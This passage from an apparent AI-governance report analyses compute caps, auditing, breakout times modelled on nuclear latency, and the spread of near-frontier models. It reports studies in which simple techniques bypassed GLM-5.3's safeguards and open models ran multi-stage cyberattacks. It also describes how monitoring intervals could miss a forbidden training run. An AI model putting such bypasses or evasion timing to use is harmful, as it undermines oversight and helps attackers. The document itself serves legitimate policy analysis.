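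Proper records would help with both problems. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a rule about when a company may use a model requires auditors to know what the company's chips are doing, because it could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored chips. Under the system Larsen and Dean describe, each company would log every job with its user, chip type and the time it ran. For jobs that run a finished model inside the company, it would also record the model's name and any AI research the job started. An auditor could then look for research jobs that a model launched before its waiting period ended. Larsen and Dean think that, with additional safeguards, auditors could keep the error in a company's reported compute use to about 6% even if the company tried to cheat.

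A limit tied to the largest training run would measure compute accurately enough, but the largest run need not produce the most capable model, as with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that rules based on the scale of pre-training become less effective as companies turn to reasoning at the time of use. The followers' limit could also rise if a company carried out a huge run with poor methods, even though nobody's best model had improved.

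Regulators could compare capability directly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. But index scores don't measure compute, and a model that scores 47 isn't 72% as capable as one that scores 65 in any useful sense. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its methods, which left Chinese models slightly further behind. If regulators set the followers' limit by the ratio of scores, a change like that would tighten it immediately.

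Gaps measured in time are easier to interpret. The same article cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, and Claude Opus 5.5, and reports that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. Such an estimate could support a lag rule, though it depends on which models the analysts compare and whether they can see companies' internal models.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits partly on another measure, perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports his November 2026 proposal that developers agree not to pass common limits until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He did not name a starting level. Perplexity would catch a small training run with unusually good algorithms, which a FLOP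 count misses. It would probably miss much of what a model gains from post-training and from reasoning at length, so it would need to be combined with the "other measurements" that Pachocki also mentions.

### Moving the reference point

Developers have a reason to influence any measure of the frontier. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some recommended ways of counting would let developers leave out substantial amounts of compute, for example by ignoring discarded branches of a training run. Under an absolute cap, undercounting helps a developer only by making its own run look smaller, but under a relative cap it can also lower its rivals' limits. If the leader reported half its true compute, followers capped at a tenth of the leader's compute would be held to a twentieth of what it actually used. If the leader were capped at twice M's compute and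 M reported half its true figure, the leader could use no more compute than M actually did.

The leader and M would therefore gain from misreporting in opposite directions, which might help an inspector. Under the multiple, the leader would want M's run to look as large as possible, so it would have a reason to report any compute M left out. But it could do so only if it could observe M's data centres, and a foreign rival would try to prevent that.

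If a lag applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, a developer could avoid the wait by releasing ten small improvements instead of one large one and claiming that none was significant. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait covers every increment, so the delay could be much shorter if the law exempted small ones. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the newest one already cleared for research, so that small improvements would add up until they triggered a wait. The regulator would then have to test models continuously, including those the company never planned to release.

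## Capping leaders only, everyone, or followers separately

A cap also has to specify which developers it binds. It can apply to leaders only, set one number for everyone, set a lower number for followers, or limit each developer to the same share of its own compute. Some of these choices have the same effect when the cap begins but very different effects once the follower buys more chips.

### Four scopes for one leader and one follower

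Suppose the leader has a million H100s and M has 100,000. Both devote 66% of their chips to capabilities research, which includes experiments as well as training. The 66% comes from Larsen and Dean's example of how an AI company without a cap might divide its compute. A government wants to reduce the leader's research to 150,000 chips, 15% of its total. The last column shows what happens if M's total grows tenfold and the leader's stays the same.

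| Scope | Leader's research chips | M's research chips at the start | Leader's advantage at the start | Leader's advantage once M has a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 660,000 | 66,000 | 10 times | none |
| 15% for the leader only | 150,000 | 66,000 | 2.3 times | M has 4.4 times as many |
| 150,000 chips for everyone | 150,000 | 66,000 | 2.3 times | none |
| 150,000 for the leader, 15,000 for M | 150,000 | 15,000 | 10 times | 10 times |
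| 15% for everyone | 150,000 | 15,000 | 10 times | none |

Capping only the leader and setting a single cap for everyone have the same effect at first, because M uses fewer than 150,000 research chips. The single cap stops M's growth once it catches up with the leader. If the cap applies only to the leader, M can grow to more than four times the leader's research compute, unless the regulator reclassifies M as a leader first.

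A lower fixed cap for M and an equal-share cap also give M the same allowance at first. Under the equal share, the allowance grows with M's total compute, so M can still catch up by buying chips. Under the lower fixed cap, M's research compute stays at a tenth of the leader's however many chips M buys, which raises a question of fairness.

An equal share becomes a looser limit if the leader keeps growing too. If the leader's total grew 4.1-fold a year, which is Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the world's AI compute, 15% of that total would exceed the original 660,000 chips after about a year. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on a company's total research compute. This cap would not loosen as companies grew, but it would bring M level with the leader, as the third row of figures shows.

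### Size tests in existing rules

Lawmakers already separate large AI developers from small ones. California's SB 53 applies its strictest requirements only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. Illinois' SB 315 also uses a size test. In June 2026, Anthropic published a legislative framework that would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research.

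All three impose duties, but none caps training. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the two state laws as transparency legislation. Anthropic's framework is stricter because it would require outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block the deployment of a model that failed these tests, but the developer could still train it.

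The choice of test determines which followers are exempt. A start-up that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing would fall under Anthropic's framework because of its spending, but California's revenue test would exempt it from the heaviest duties. Under a transparency law, that exemption means some reports are missing, but a cap with the same test would let the start-up build models that the leaders were forbidden to build.

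Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, object to using compute as a proxy for risk because a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one. They would regulate systems based on how people use them and whether the training data suits that use. This is a good objection to exempting small developers from every rule, but it is weaker against a cap meant to prevent superintelligence if building superintelligence takes far more compute than small developers have.

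### Quotas by country

The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries instead of companies. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* describes three tiers of importing countries. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most of the rest had quotas of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each for 2025 to 2027, although companies that met security conditions could ship more.

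At 40% utilization, 50,000 H100s complete about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in three months. The quota would therefore have limited the largest run that a country in the middle tier could host, without forbidding anyone to train. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, the Trump administration approved large chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia after withdrawing the rule. In December 2025, the administration allowed the sale of certain advanced chips to mainland China.

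A quota on the chips in a country does little if its companies can rent chips elsewhere. Chinese companies did this on a large scale, especially in Malaysia, so in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule based on who uses the chips rather than where they are. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that suppliers now need a licence to ship chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100 equivalents. Any firm whose ultimate parent is Chinese counts as a Chinese company. The rule does not yet cover data centres in the United States, so Chinese companies could still rent chips there.

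This rule is the closest thing in force to a separate, lower limit for followers, though the government can grant exceptions through licences. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. Each tenth of that rented compute that the rule blocks would set the growth of China's frontier compute back just over a month by the end of 2028. The estimate covers only compute, and Chinese developers could offset part of the loss by copying American models. The United States also might not enforce the rule strictly.

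### Regulating firms instead of models

Most of these tests combine the size of a model with the size of its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the developer matters more. They would apply frontier rules to companies whose annual spending on AI research or compute exceeds a threshold. In 2025, this would have covered about five to ten American firms.

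Ball and Ramakrishnan start from the problem of keeping a model threshold up to date. Critics of the vetoed California bill of 2024 pointed out that as compute became cheaper, its threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover many models far from the frontier, so legislators added the condition that training must have cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the compute used to run it, both of which a rule triggered by training compute can miss.

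Some dangers also have little to do with any particular model. For example, a company can fail to protect its algorithmic secrets, or an employee can sabotage its safety systems. American law already regulates banks and insurers as firms, partly because their products change too quickly for regulators to write a rule for each one.

The argument is about duties, but it also applies to caps. A company can comply with a limit on single runs by training twenty models just below it, and its experiments may not count at all. A limit on the company's total research compute covers both the training runs and the experiments. However, a spending test misses a small firm with unusually efficient algorithms, and a company can change its legal boundaries much more easily than the number of operations in a training run.

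### The same share for every company

The share cap that Larsen and Dean proposed in November 2026 is a rule for firms. It starts with disclosure, in which a company classifies each job in its logs as capabilities research or something else. In the example without a cap, 64% of compute goes directly to capabilities research and a further 2% serves customers but also produces data for training, for a total of 66%. Serving customers takes another 19%, and the rest goes to safeguards, other research and idle chips.

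The company would publish a breakdown like this, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classified as non-capabilities research. An independent auditor would check the breakdown. Larsen and Dean want the figures to appear where false reporting has legal consequences, such as in a company's financial disclosures, because executives might lie or employees might conceal work from them.

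Companies would then have to move compute out of capabilities research. In an example with a 20% cap, the share of compute serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the shares for safeguards and for other research each rise from 4% to 11%. Companies could thus earn money with most of the chips they moved. Larsen and Dean think a 15% cap would gain a year, which they want governments to use to negotiate something more durable.

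The effect of any of these caps depends on what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to count too much rather than too little. They say the safest definition would include everything an AI company does, but would leave no room for safety research or for serving customers. They accept fuzzy boundaries and leave out work that needs little compute. A broad definition might hurt a follower more, since it has fewer customers to serve with the chips it can no longer use for research.

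An appendix to the proposal describes how a rule could cover only frontier companies. This would spare thousands of small firms the cost of logging and audits. It would also turn an equal share into a cap on leaders alone. In the example with M, the leader's advantage would fall from 10 to 2.3.

### Whether followers would overtake a capped leader

Opponents of slowing American companies usually worry about China. Qian quotes Amodei's worry that if democracies slow down by more than their current lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. A 15% cap on American companies alone would test this claim.

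If both sides use 66% of their compute for research before the cap, and the cap cuts the leader's share to 15%, the leader still has more research compute than an uncapped follower if its total compute is more than 4.4 times as large (66 divided by 15). Estimates of the American advantage fall both above and below 4.4.

| Leader's advantage in total compute | Both capped at 15% | Leader alone capped at 15% |
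|---|---|---|
| 16 times (American and Chinese developers, cited by ChinaTalk) | 16 times | 3.6 times |
| 9 times (the two countries, Parrack) | 9 times | 2 times |
| 3.5 times (one leading developer in each country, Parrack) | 3.5 times | 0.8 times |

In the last row, the American developer has less research compute than its Chinese rival but starts about seven months ahead. If research speed grows with roughly the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimates imply, the 15% cap would slow the American developer to about 48% of its former speed. The Chinese developer, working without help, would move at about 53% of that former speed. At those speeds, the Chinese developer would take ten years to close the seven-month gap. If the American developer stopped completely, closing the gap would take about 13 months.

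The square-root rule is crude, and the calculation leaves out both the help the leader gets from its own better models and what the follower can copy. Still, the figure for a complete stop is close to the estimate by Lifland and colleagues that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A cap that slows the leader by half is very different from one that stops it.

#### How much followers depend on the leader

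How fast a follower would progress without help is the least certain part of this. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). If the leader slows, followers have fewer new answers to train on.

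In December 2026 ChinaTalk tried to put a number on this dependence. The calculation combines three figures:

- Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average.
- The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calculates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capability has increased with compute in the past.
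- IFP attributes about 6.5 months of catching up to distillation, based on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model.

Adding the 6.5 months to the observed seven-month lag gives 13 to 14 months without American help. ChinaTalk suspects the true dependence is somewhat greater, because followers also gain in other ways. A developer that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice tasks for much less than the leader paid.

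The predicted lead depends heavily on the compute ratio. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, IFP's figures imply about three and a quarter months per doubling. Parrack's ratio of 3.5 for individual developers would then predict a lead of only six months. Epoch AI observes about the same lead, so there would be no discrepancy for distillation to explain. The right ratio depends on whether Chinese developers can combine their chips and how many chips each country uses for research, which outsiders can only estimate.

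There is also little direct evidence on distillation. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. The gain is large, but it came from a small model copying a better one in a subject with checkable answers. The article also quotes Saif Khan's estimate that the Chinese lag could almost double without distillation. Khan has co-written policy work for IFP, so his estimate may not be independent of IFP's.

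Epoch AI's seven-month figure is based on public release dates, and ChinaTalk would add two months because American companies keep their best models internal for longer. The figure is also an average, which hides the jumps between releases. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. Epoch AI measures the first, but a government deciding whether to slow its companies needs to know the second, which could be much longer for a follower with fewer chips.

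American companies may soon provide better evidence by making distillation harder. Anthropic believes its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find workarounds. If the restrictions hold and the Chinese lag barely grows, ChinaTalk's estimate is too high. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag may grow to nine months, but tighter chip controls could also contribute.

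#### What this implies about slowing leaders

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' compute or methods would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. A slower leader also slows its followers, and copying the leader can help them catch up but not overtake it. A leader that delayed the public release of its models would even more directly deny followers new material to copy, and might keep or widen its true lead.

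Some followers don't copy, however. In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff that the company would not use distillation, because it could help them approach the frontier but would make the frontier hard to pass. According to Hindustan Times, he acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. This supports the view that distillation helps followers a lot. But a cap on American companies would slow ByteDance less than a rival that depended on their models, and ByteDance could eventually overtake those companies if its own methods improved.

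The Chinese evidence is even less reassuring about followers in the leader's own country. According to Epoch AI's figures for December 2025, OpenAI had about 2.8 times as many chips as SpaceXAI. If SpaceXAI devoted 66% of its compute to capabilities research while a cap limited OpenAI to 15%, SpaceXAI would have over one and a half times as much research compute as OpenAI. It could also hire OpenAI's researchers. A cap on leaders would therefore have to cover every developer with more than about 23% of the largest company's compute to prevent an exempt rival from having more research compute than the leader from the start.

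### Mergers, subsidies and boundaries

Suppose the regulator draws the boundary at 200,000 chips. Developers above it may use 15% of their chips for capabilities research, and those below it can still use 66%. M has 100,000 chips and considers merging with a follower that has 150,000. The two companies can use 165,000 chips for this research if they stay separate, but only 37,500 if they merge, because the merged company would be a leader.

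They would probably stay separate and share their results by contract. Under an equal 15% share for everyone, they would have 37,500 research chips between them whether they merged or not, so the cap would neither encourage nor discourage a merger. A leader has an incentive to split into several companies below the boundary. Counting affiliates together, as California does, prevents the simplest version of this, but not an alliance between companies with different owners.

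A leader could also pay an exempt follower to do its research. If the leader bought M another 95,000 chips, M would still be below the boundary and could use all the new chips for capabilities research. M would then have 161,000 research chips, more than the leader's 150,000, and could license its discoveries to the leader.

Lifland and colleagues describe a similar loophole, in which an outside customer uses a company's model to generate training data and sends back the best of it. They would ban capped companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data. Those rules would not stop M from sending back a new algorithm. A regulator could count M's chips towards the leader's total whenever the leader paid for them or received the results, but would then need to inspect contracts as well as data centres.

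Ordinary business deals would make this difficult. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that companies led by rivals such as Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have worked together to secure computing power. The owner and the user of rented chips could each claim that the other was responsible for them. Counting the chips against both might discourage leaders from renting to small developers that had no part in any evasion.

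The boundary also gives M a reason to stop growing. With 199,000 chips, M can use about 131,000 for research, but with 201,000 it would be allowed to use only about 30,000. It would then need roughly 875,000 chips in total to get back to using 131,000 for research. M would probably stay just below the boundary or lobby whoever can move it.

A graduated cap, like income tax bands, would remove the cliff. Every developer could use 66% of its first 200,000 chips for capabilities research and 15% of any beyond that. M's allowance would then rise slightly as it crossed the boundary, from about 131,000 chips to about 132,000. But the leader could use 252,000 chips for research instead of 150,000. To hold the leader at 150,000, the regulator would have to lower the upper rate to 2.25%, and a follower growing past 200,000 chips would then gain very little research compute from adding more.

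## How fast a developer at the cap could exceed it

A developer under a training cap keeps its chips, so if it stops complying, even after years, its hardware determines how soon it can train a forbidden model. Breakout time is how long a developer at the cap would need to train a system above a stated danger level if it stopped complying. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means the time a country would need to make enough material for one bomb.

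### Chips held and models trained

Breakout time is the compute a dangerous system needs divided by the rate at which the developer can supply it:

breakout time = D / (e × N × s × u)

- D is the danger level in FLOP, assuming the methods developers use in their permitted runs.
- e is any efficiency gain not yet used, such as a method that a treaty bans or that helps only in larger runs. Without such gains, e is 1.
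- N is the number of chips.
- s is the speed of each chip, about 10^15 FLOP per second for an H100.
- u is utilisation, the fraction of that speed that does useful work, here 40%.

Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP and a system trained with 10^27 FLOP would be dangerous. Training that system would take about 29 million H100-days. A leader with a million H100s would need 29 days, and M, with 100,000, would need 290. Their breakout times differ tenfold even if they have converged in compute and capability by training their best models with exactly 10^26 FLOP and the same methods.

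The next table includes two real companies, using Epoch AI's estimates of the chips they used in December 2025.

| H100s or equivalent | Days to 10^27 FLOP | With an unused threefold efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,900 | 960 |
| 100,000 (M) | 290 | 96 |
| 615,000 (SpaceXAI) | 47 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 (the leader) | 29 | 10 |
| 1,740,000 (OpenAI) | 17 | 6 |

These times are probably too short for a real company. It would have to take every chip away from its customers and experiments, and make chips in different places work on one model. Large runs also sometimes fail, and a new model needs post-training before it is very useful. But these delays might add weeks rather than years, and a company that expected to exceed the cap could prepare for some of them.

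### Whether others could act in time

A cap deters a breakout only if others can notice it, agree on what to do and act before the run ends. They may have less than the full breakout time, because a forbidden run can look like a permitted one until it passes the cap. With C as the cap, the warning time is:

warning time = (D − C) / (e × N × s × u)

The leader passes a cap of 10^26 FLOP on the third day, which leaves 26 days. With a cap of 5 × 10^26, only about two weeks would remain. A lower cap therefore gives more warning, but never more than the breakout time. Warning can start earlier if developers must declare their runs in advance, as MIRI's draft agreement requires, because an undeclared run is then a violation from the first day.

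How long detection takes depends on the kind of monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish methods that catch forbidden work while it is running, such as cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, from audits that expose a false declaration afterwards. Audits help against a breakout only if they are frequent enough. Larsen and Dean suggested publishing compute use every two weeks. At that interval, a leader that started its run just after one report would be almost halfway through by the next. If it had an unused threefold efficiency gain, it would already have finished.

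Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a data centre must be for others to find it, but not how long finding it would take. Their estimates are reassuring if the danger level is high. A developer would need about 80,000 H100s to reach 10^27 FLOP within a year, and satellites reliably reveal sites with 10,000. But if the danger level were 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 H100s would reach it in only 29 days, and 1,000 would reach it in 290. There are also many more small sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

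Inspectors also need to know which building a chip is in before they can check what it is doing. Epoch AI has identified the building for only 15% of frontier chips, in a survey limited to large sites.

The response could be fast in principle, because the operator of a monitored data centre can cut the power to every chip from a single point. But if the operator is breaking the rule, or its government supports it, other countries have to rely on diplomacy, sanctions or force. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would respond and how. Davidson's worry about Plan A, that a delay of even a few days could be fatal, applies to any developer with a breakout time of a few weeks.

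### Countries that could build a bomb

Political scientists have studied a similar condition in countries, called nuclear latency, which is the ability to build nuclear weapons quickly without having done so. Japan is a common example. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter by Matthew Fuhrmann, cites a 1999 American intelligence assessment that Japan could make a crude bomb within a year. Other estimates range from less than six months to two years.

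The chapter also describes a breakout attempt interrupted by war. In August 1990, just after invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash programme to build a bomb by the following April. An American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in mid-January and had liberated Kuwait by the end of February, several weeks before Iraq's target date. The coalition was responding to the invasion, and Iraq might have missed its deadline anyway. Still, a response that took five and a half months would have come in time to interrupt M's 290-day run. The leader's 29-day run would have ended more than three months before the first airstrike.

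Researchers disagree about whether nuclear latency protects a country or endangers it. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) lists the plants that enriched uranium or extracted plutonium between 1939 and 2012. Making this material is the hardest step towards a bomb. Thirty-one countries developed the capacity to make it, and only ten of them went on to build weapons.

Fuhrmann and Tkach then examined pairs of countries from 1945 to 2000 to see when one started a military dispute with the other. If a country was latent, meaning it had a working plant but no weapons, the other was nearly 40% less likely to start a dispute with it in a given year. This result held when they accounted for active weapons programmes. Latent countries also seemed more likely to start disputes themselves, but that link disappeared after the same adjustment. Fuhrmann and Tkach called the evidence preliminary,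 and the correlation does not show that latency caused the difference.

Two years later, Mehta and Whitlark reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*. They used a different research design, looked at violent disputes, and found no sign that latency deterred attacks. Countries with latency were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes.

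In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) argues that the effect depends on what a country seems to be trying to do. He used United Nations votes from 1946 to 2010 to measure how closely pairs of rivals agreed on foreign policy. Agreement rose by 8–12% for at least six years when one rival acquired a plant but did not race for a bomb, and fell by 10–32% when it did race. Restrained countries also had fewer international crises, while racing brought a significant risk of preventive attack and led to arms races.

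This could explain some of the disagreement between the earlier studies, but the evidence has limits. Votes at the United Nations are very different from decisions about war. Fuhrmann also classified countries by what they did, although deterrence depends on what their rivals believed, and officials within one government can hold different beliefs. He considers the statistics secondary to his case studies.

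The studies also contain little evidence on how the length of the delay matters. Fuhrmann and Tkach's test counts any country with a working plant as latent. According to Lodgaard, who reviewed Fuhrmann's book, 13 of the 33 countries in its updated data could make only laboratory quantities of material, ten could make enough for at least one bomb, and another ten armed themselves. Volpe (2017) addresses this more directly in *Atomic Leverage*, arguing that a country seeking concessions from Washington has a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. If it is too far from a bomb, its threat is not believable, and if it is too close, others may act to stop it.

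For AI, this suggests that a short breakout time can provoke rivals as well as deter them. A developer would seem to be racing if it bought far more chips than its customers needed, and would be easier to trust if it let others inspect its chips. But a million chips that serve customers look much the same whether or not their owner plans to break the cap.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A response to a developer exceeding the cap has to come before the training run ends, whereas a response to a nuclear breakout may still be useful after the country has enough material for a bomb. The country still has to build the weapon and fit it to a missile, and it needs more material for each further bomb. A developer can copy a model once it is trained. Barnett notes that a model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and he considers controlling the small clusters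 that could run it much harder than preventing the training. Once a dangerous model exists, destroying the data centre that trained it may achieve very little, because a copy could run almost anywhere.

MIRI also had to propose its limit without knowing the danger level, whereas nuclear inspectors know roughly how much material a bomb takes. If the true danger level were 2 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^27, the leader's breakout time would be six days instead of 29. The leader would pass the cap only three days before it had a dangerous model, and it might not know that it was so close.

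### Which caps lengthen breakout time

A cap on training runs limits the models a developer has, but not the chips it could use for a breakout. The next table applies several rules to the leader with a million H100s. The last column assumes that, unless the rule prevents it, the leader's computing power grows 4.1-fold in a year, which is Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the world. The danger level stays at 10^27 FLOP throughout.

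| Rule | Breakout time at the start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs (fixed, falling or staged) | 29 days | 7 days |
| 15% share cap | 29 days | 7 days |
| Freeze on each developer's chips | 29 days | 29 days |
| Speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second (Aguirre) | 290 days | 290 days |
| Speed limit of 10^19 FLOP per second (Miotti and colleagues) | 8 years | 8 years |

A falling cap does not help here, because better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous system needs whether or not the cap falls. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold, all the times in the last column shrink to a third, and the leader under a training cap is just over two days from a dangerous system. Lowering M's training cap under a frontier-relative scheme would not lengthen its breakout time either, as long as M kept its 100,000 chips.

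Under a share cap, the leader keeps all its chips, but most of them are serving customers. To break out in 29 days, it would have to cut those customers off, and they would notice immediately. It could avoid alerting them by using only the 150,000 chips it may devote to research, but breaking out would then take 193 days.

The speed limits lengthen breakout time the most because they restrict the size of a cluster. Both would lose much of their effect if the leader could train one model across many clusters, so they depend on controls over how clusters connect. The times in the table are based on 40% utilisation, and a cluster running at full speed would take less time.

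Quotas on chips do not depend on keeping clusters apart. The AI Diffusion rule would have allowed a middle-tier country roughly 50,000 chips, which would need about 19 months to reach 10^27 FLOP. A freeze on chips would stop the leader's fleet from growing and shortening its breakout time, and Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt chip production if necessary. But a freeze would lengthen breakout time only if the leader gave up chips. A ban on algorithmic research would also keep breakout time from shrinking, although methods that researchers had discovered but could not use would count towards e.

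Controls built into the chips could stop a run before it finished. Several proposals include kill switches or chips that work only with a valid licence. If licences lasted a week and other countries had to agree to each renewal, the leader would need at least four renewals during a 29-day run. OpenAI's December 2025 fleet, with an unused threefold gain, could finish within one licence period, so the period would have to shrink as fleets grew and algorithms improved.

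When governments do not trust such controls, Barnett's last resort is to switch chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. That would lengthen breakout time by however long it took to restart the chips, but nobody could use them to serve customers while they were off.

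## The case that many developers near the cap are a proliferation danger

A developer can cause harm without ever exceeding the cap. If the permitted models are themselves dangerous, every company that reaches the limit has something that a criminal could misuse, a spy could steal or its own engineers could lose control of. The argument that convergence below a cap amounts to proliferation goes like this:

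1. Models just below the cap can do serious harm.
2. Each additional developer that holds one adds a chance of misuse, theft or accident.
3. More holders make it harder to reach agreements and to monitor compliance.
4. Some holders will publish their weights, which nobody can recall.

If all of this is true, a cap that lets twenty developers reach a given level is more dangerous than one that lets only three reach it.

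### What models slightly behind the frontier can do

Most of the evidence on harm concerns cyberattacks. Open-weight models are a useful test because they trail the frontier by only a few months and anyone can download them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

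One of the institute's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, another Chinese model released a few weeks later, reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with an American government centre. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. They were also much better at exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. They gained the ability to run any code in about 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

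GLM-5.3 followed in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks in tests by the security firm Irregular and refused none. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, but the US government's standards agency rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. The agency put it about four months behind the leaders, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag.

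People are already using such models in attacks. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes how one person or a small team targeted at least 19 organisations in August and September with GLM 5.2 and two versions of DeepSeek V4. The attackers often typed little more than a web domain and a one-line goal. They broke into or took data from ten of the organisations, and the stolen data included more than a million member records from an American teachers' union. The researchers who investigated found that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their sophistication, and most of the flaws were familiar.

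This is good evidence that near-frontier models help with crime and espionage, but much weaker evidence that they could cause a catastrophe, because the simulated company network had no active defenders and contained a route planted for the attacker.

Frontier models have since improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, broke into a better-protected network with no attack route planted in it in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) cautions that the network was small, no human defenders watched it, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one of them could do the same in the first half of 2027, but AISI warns that the past gap does not predict whether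 open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

### A cap low enough to keep models harmless

A regulator could try to avoid this problem by setting a lower cap, as MIRI's draft agreement does. If nobody can build a seriously harmful model under the cap, the number of developers who reach it doesn't matter.

But many more developers can reach a low cap, because a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a thousandth as much as one of 10^27. If the regulator overestimates how much compute a dangerous model takes, or algorithms improve faster than the cap falls, hundreds of organisations rather than a dozen could afford to train one. The objection is sound only while the regulator keeps the cap safely below the danger level, which nobody knows how to measure. It also does not cover models people have already downloaded, such as GLM-5.3.

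### How risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose each holder has a 2% chance a year of causing a serious incident, and the chances are independent. With n holders, the chance of at least one incident is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

That comes to 5.9% for three holders, 18% for ten and 33% for twenty. Ten is roughly the number of developers that might gather below a cap of 10^27 FLOP within a few years. The 2% is an illustration, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the real figure.

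In practice, developers also share some risks. If they all use the same software to protect their weights, one flaw could expose every developer's weights at once. The next table keeps each holder's risk at 2% but varies how much of it comes from a shared cause.

| Source of each holder's risk | Chance of an incident with three holders | With twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely its own | 5.9% | 33% |
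| About half shared | 4.0% | 19% |
| Entirely shared | 2% | 2% |

In the last row, incidents are rarer, but each one affects all twenty holders. The expected number of holders affected each year is 0.4 in every version of the twenty-holder case. Correlation is therefore worse if society can cope with one stolen model but not with twenty.

Safeguards vary as well. Suppose eighteen of the twenty holders are careful and each have a 0.5% chance of an incident, while the other two each have a 15.5% chance. The average is still 2%, and the chance of at least one incident barely changes, at 35%. Removing ten of the careful holders would lower it only to 31%, but removing the two careless ones would lower it to 9%. A thief who wants one copy of a permitted model also needs to target only the least protected holder. A regulator could therefore achieve more by enforcing a minimum security standard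 than by limiting the number of developers.

### Sagan on new nuclear states

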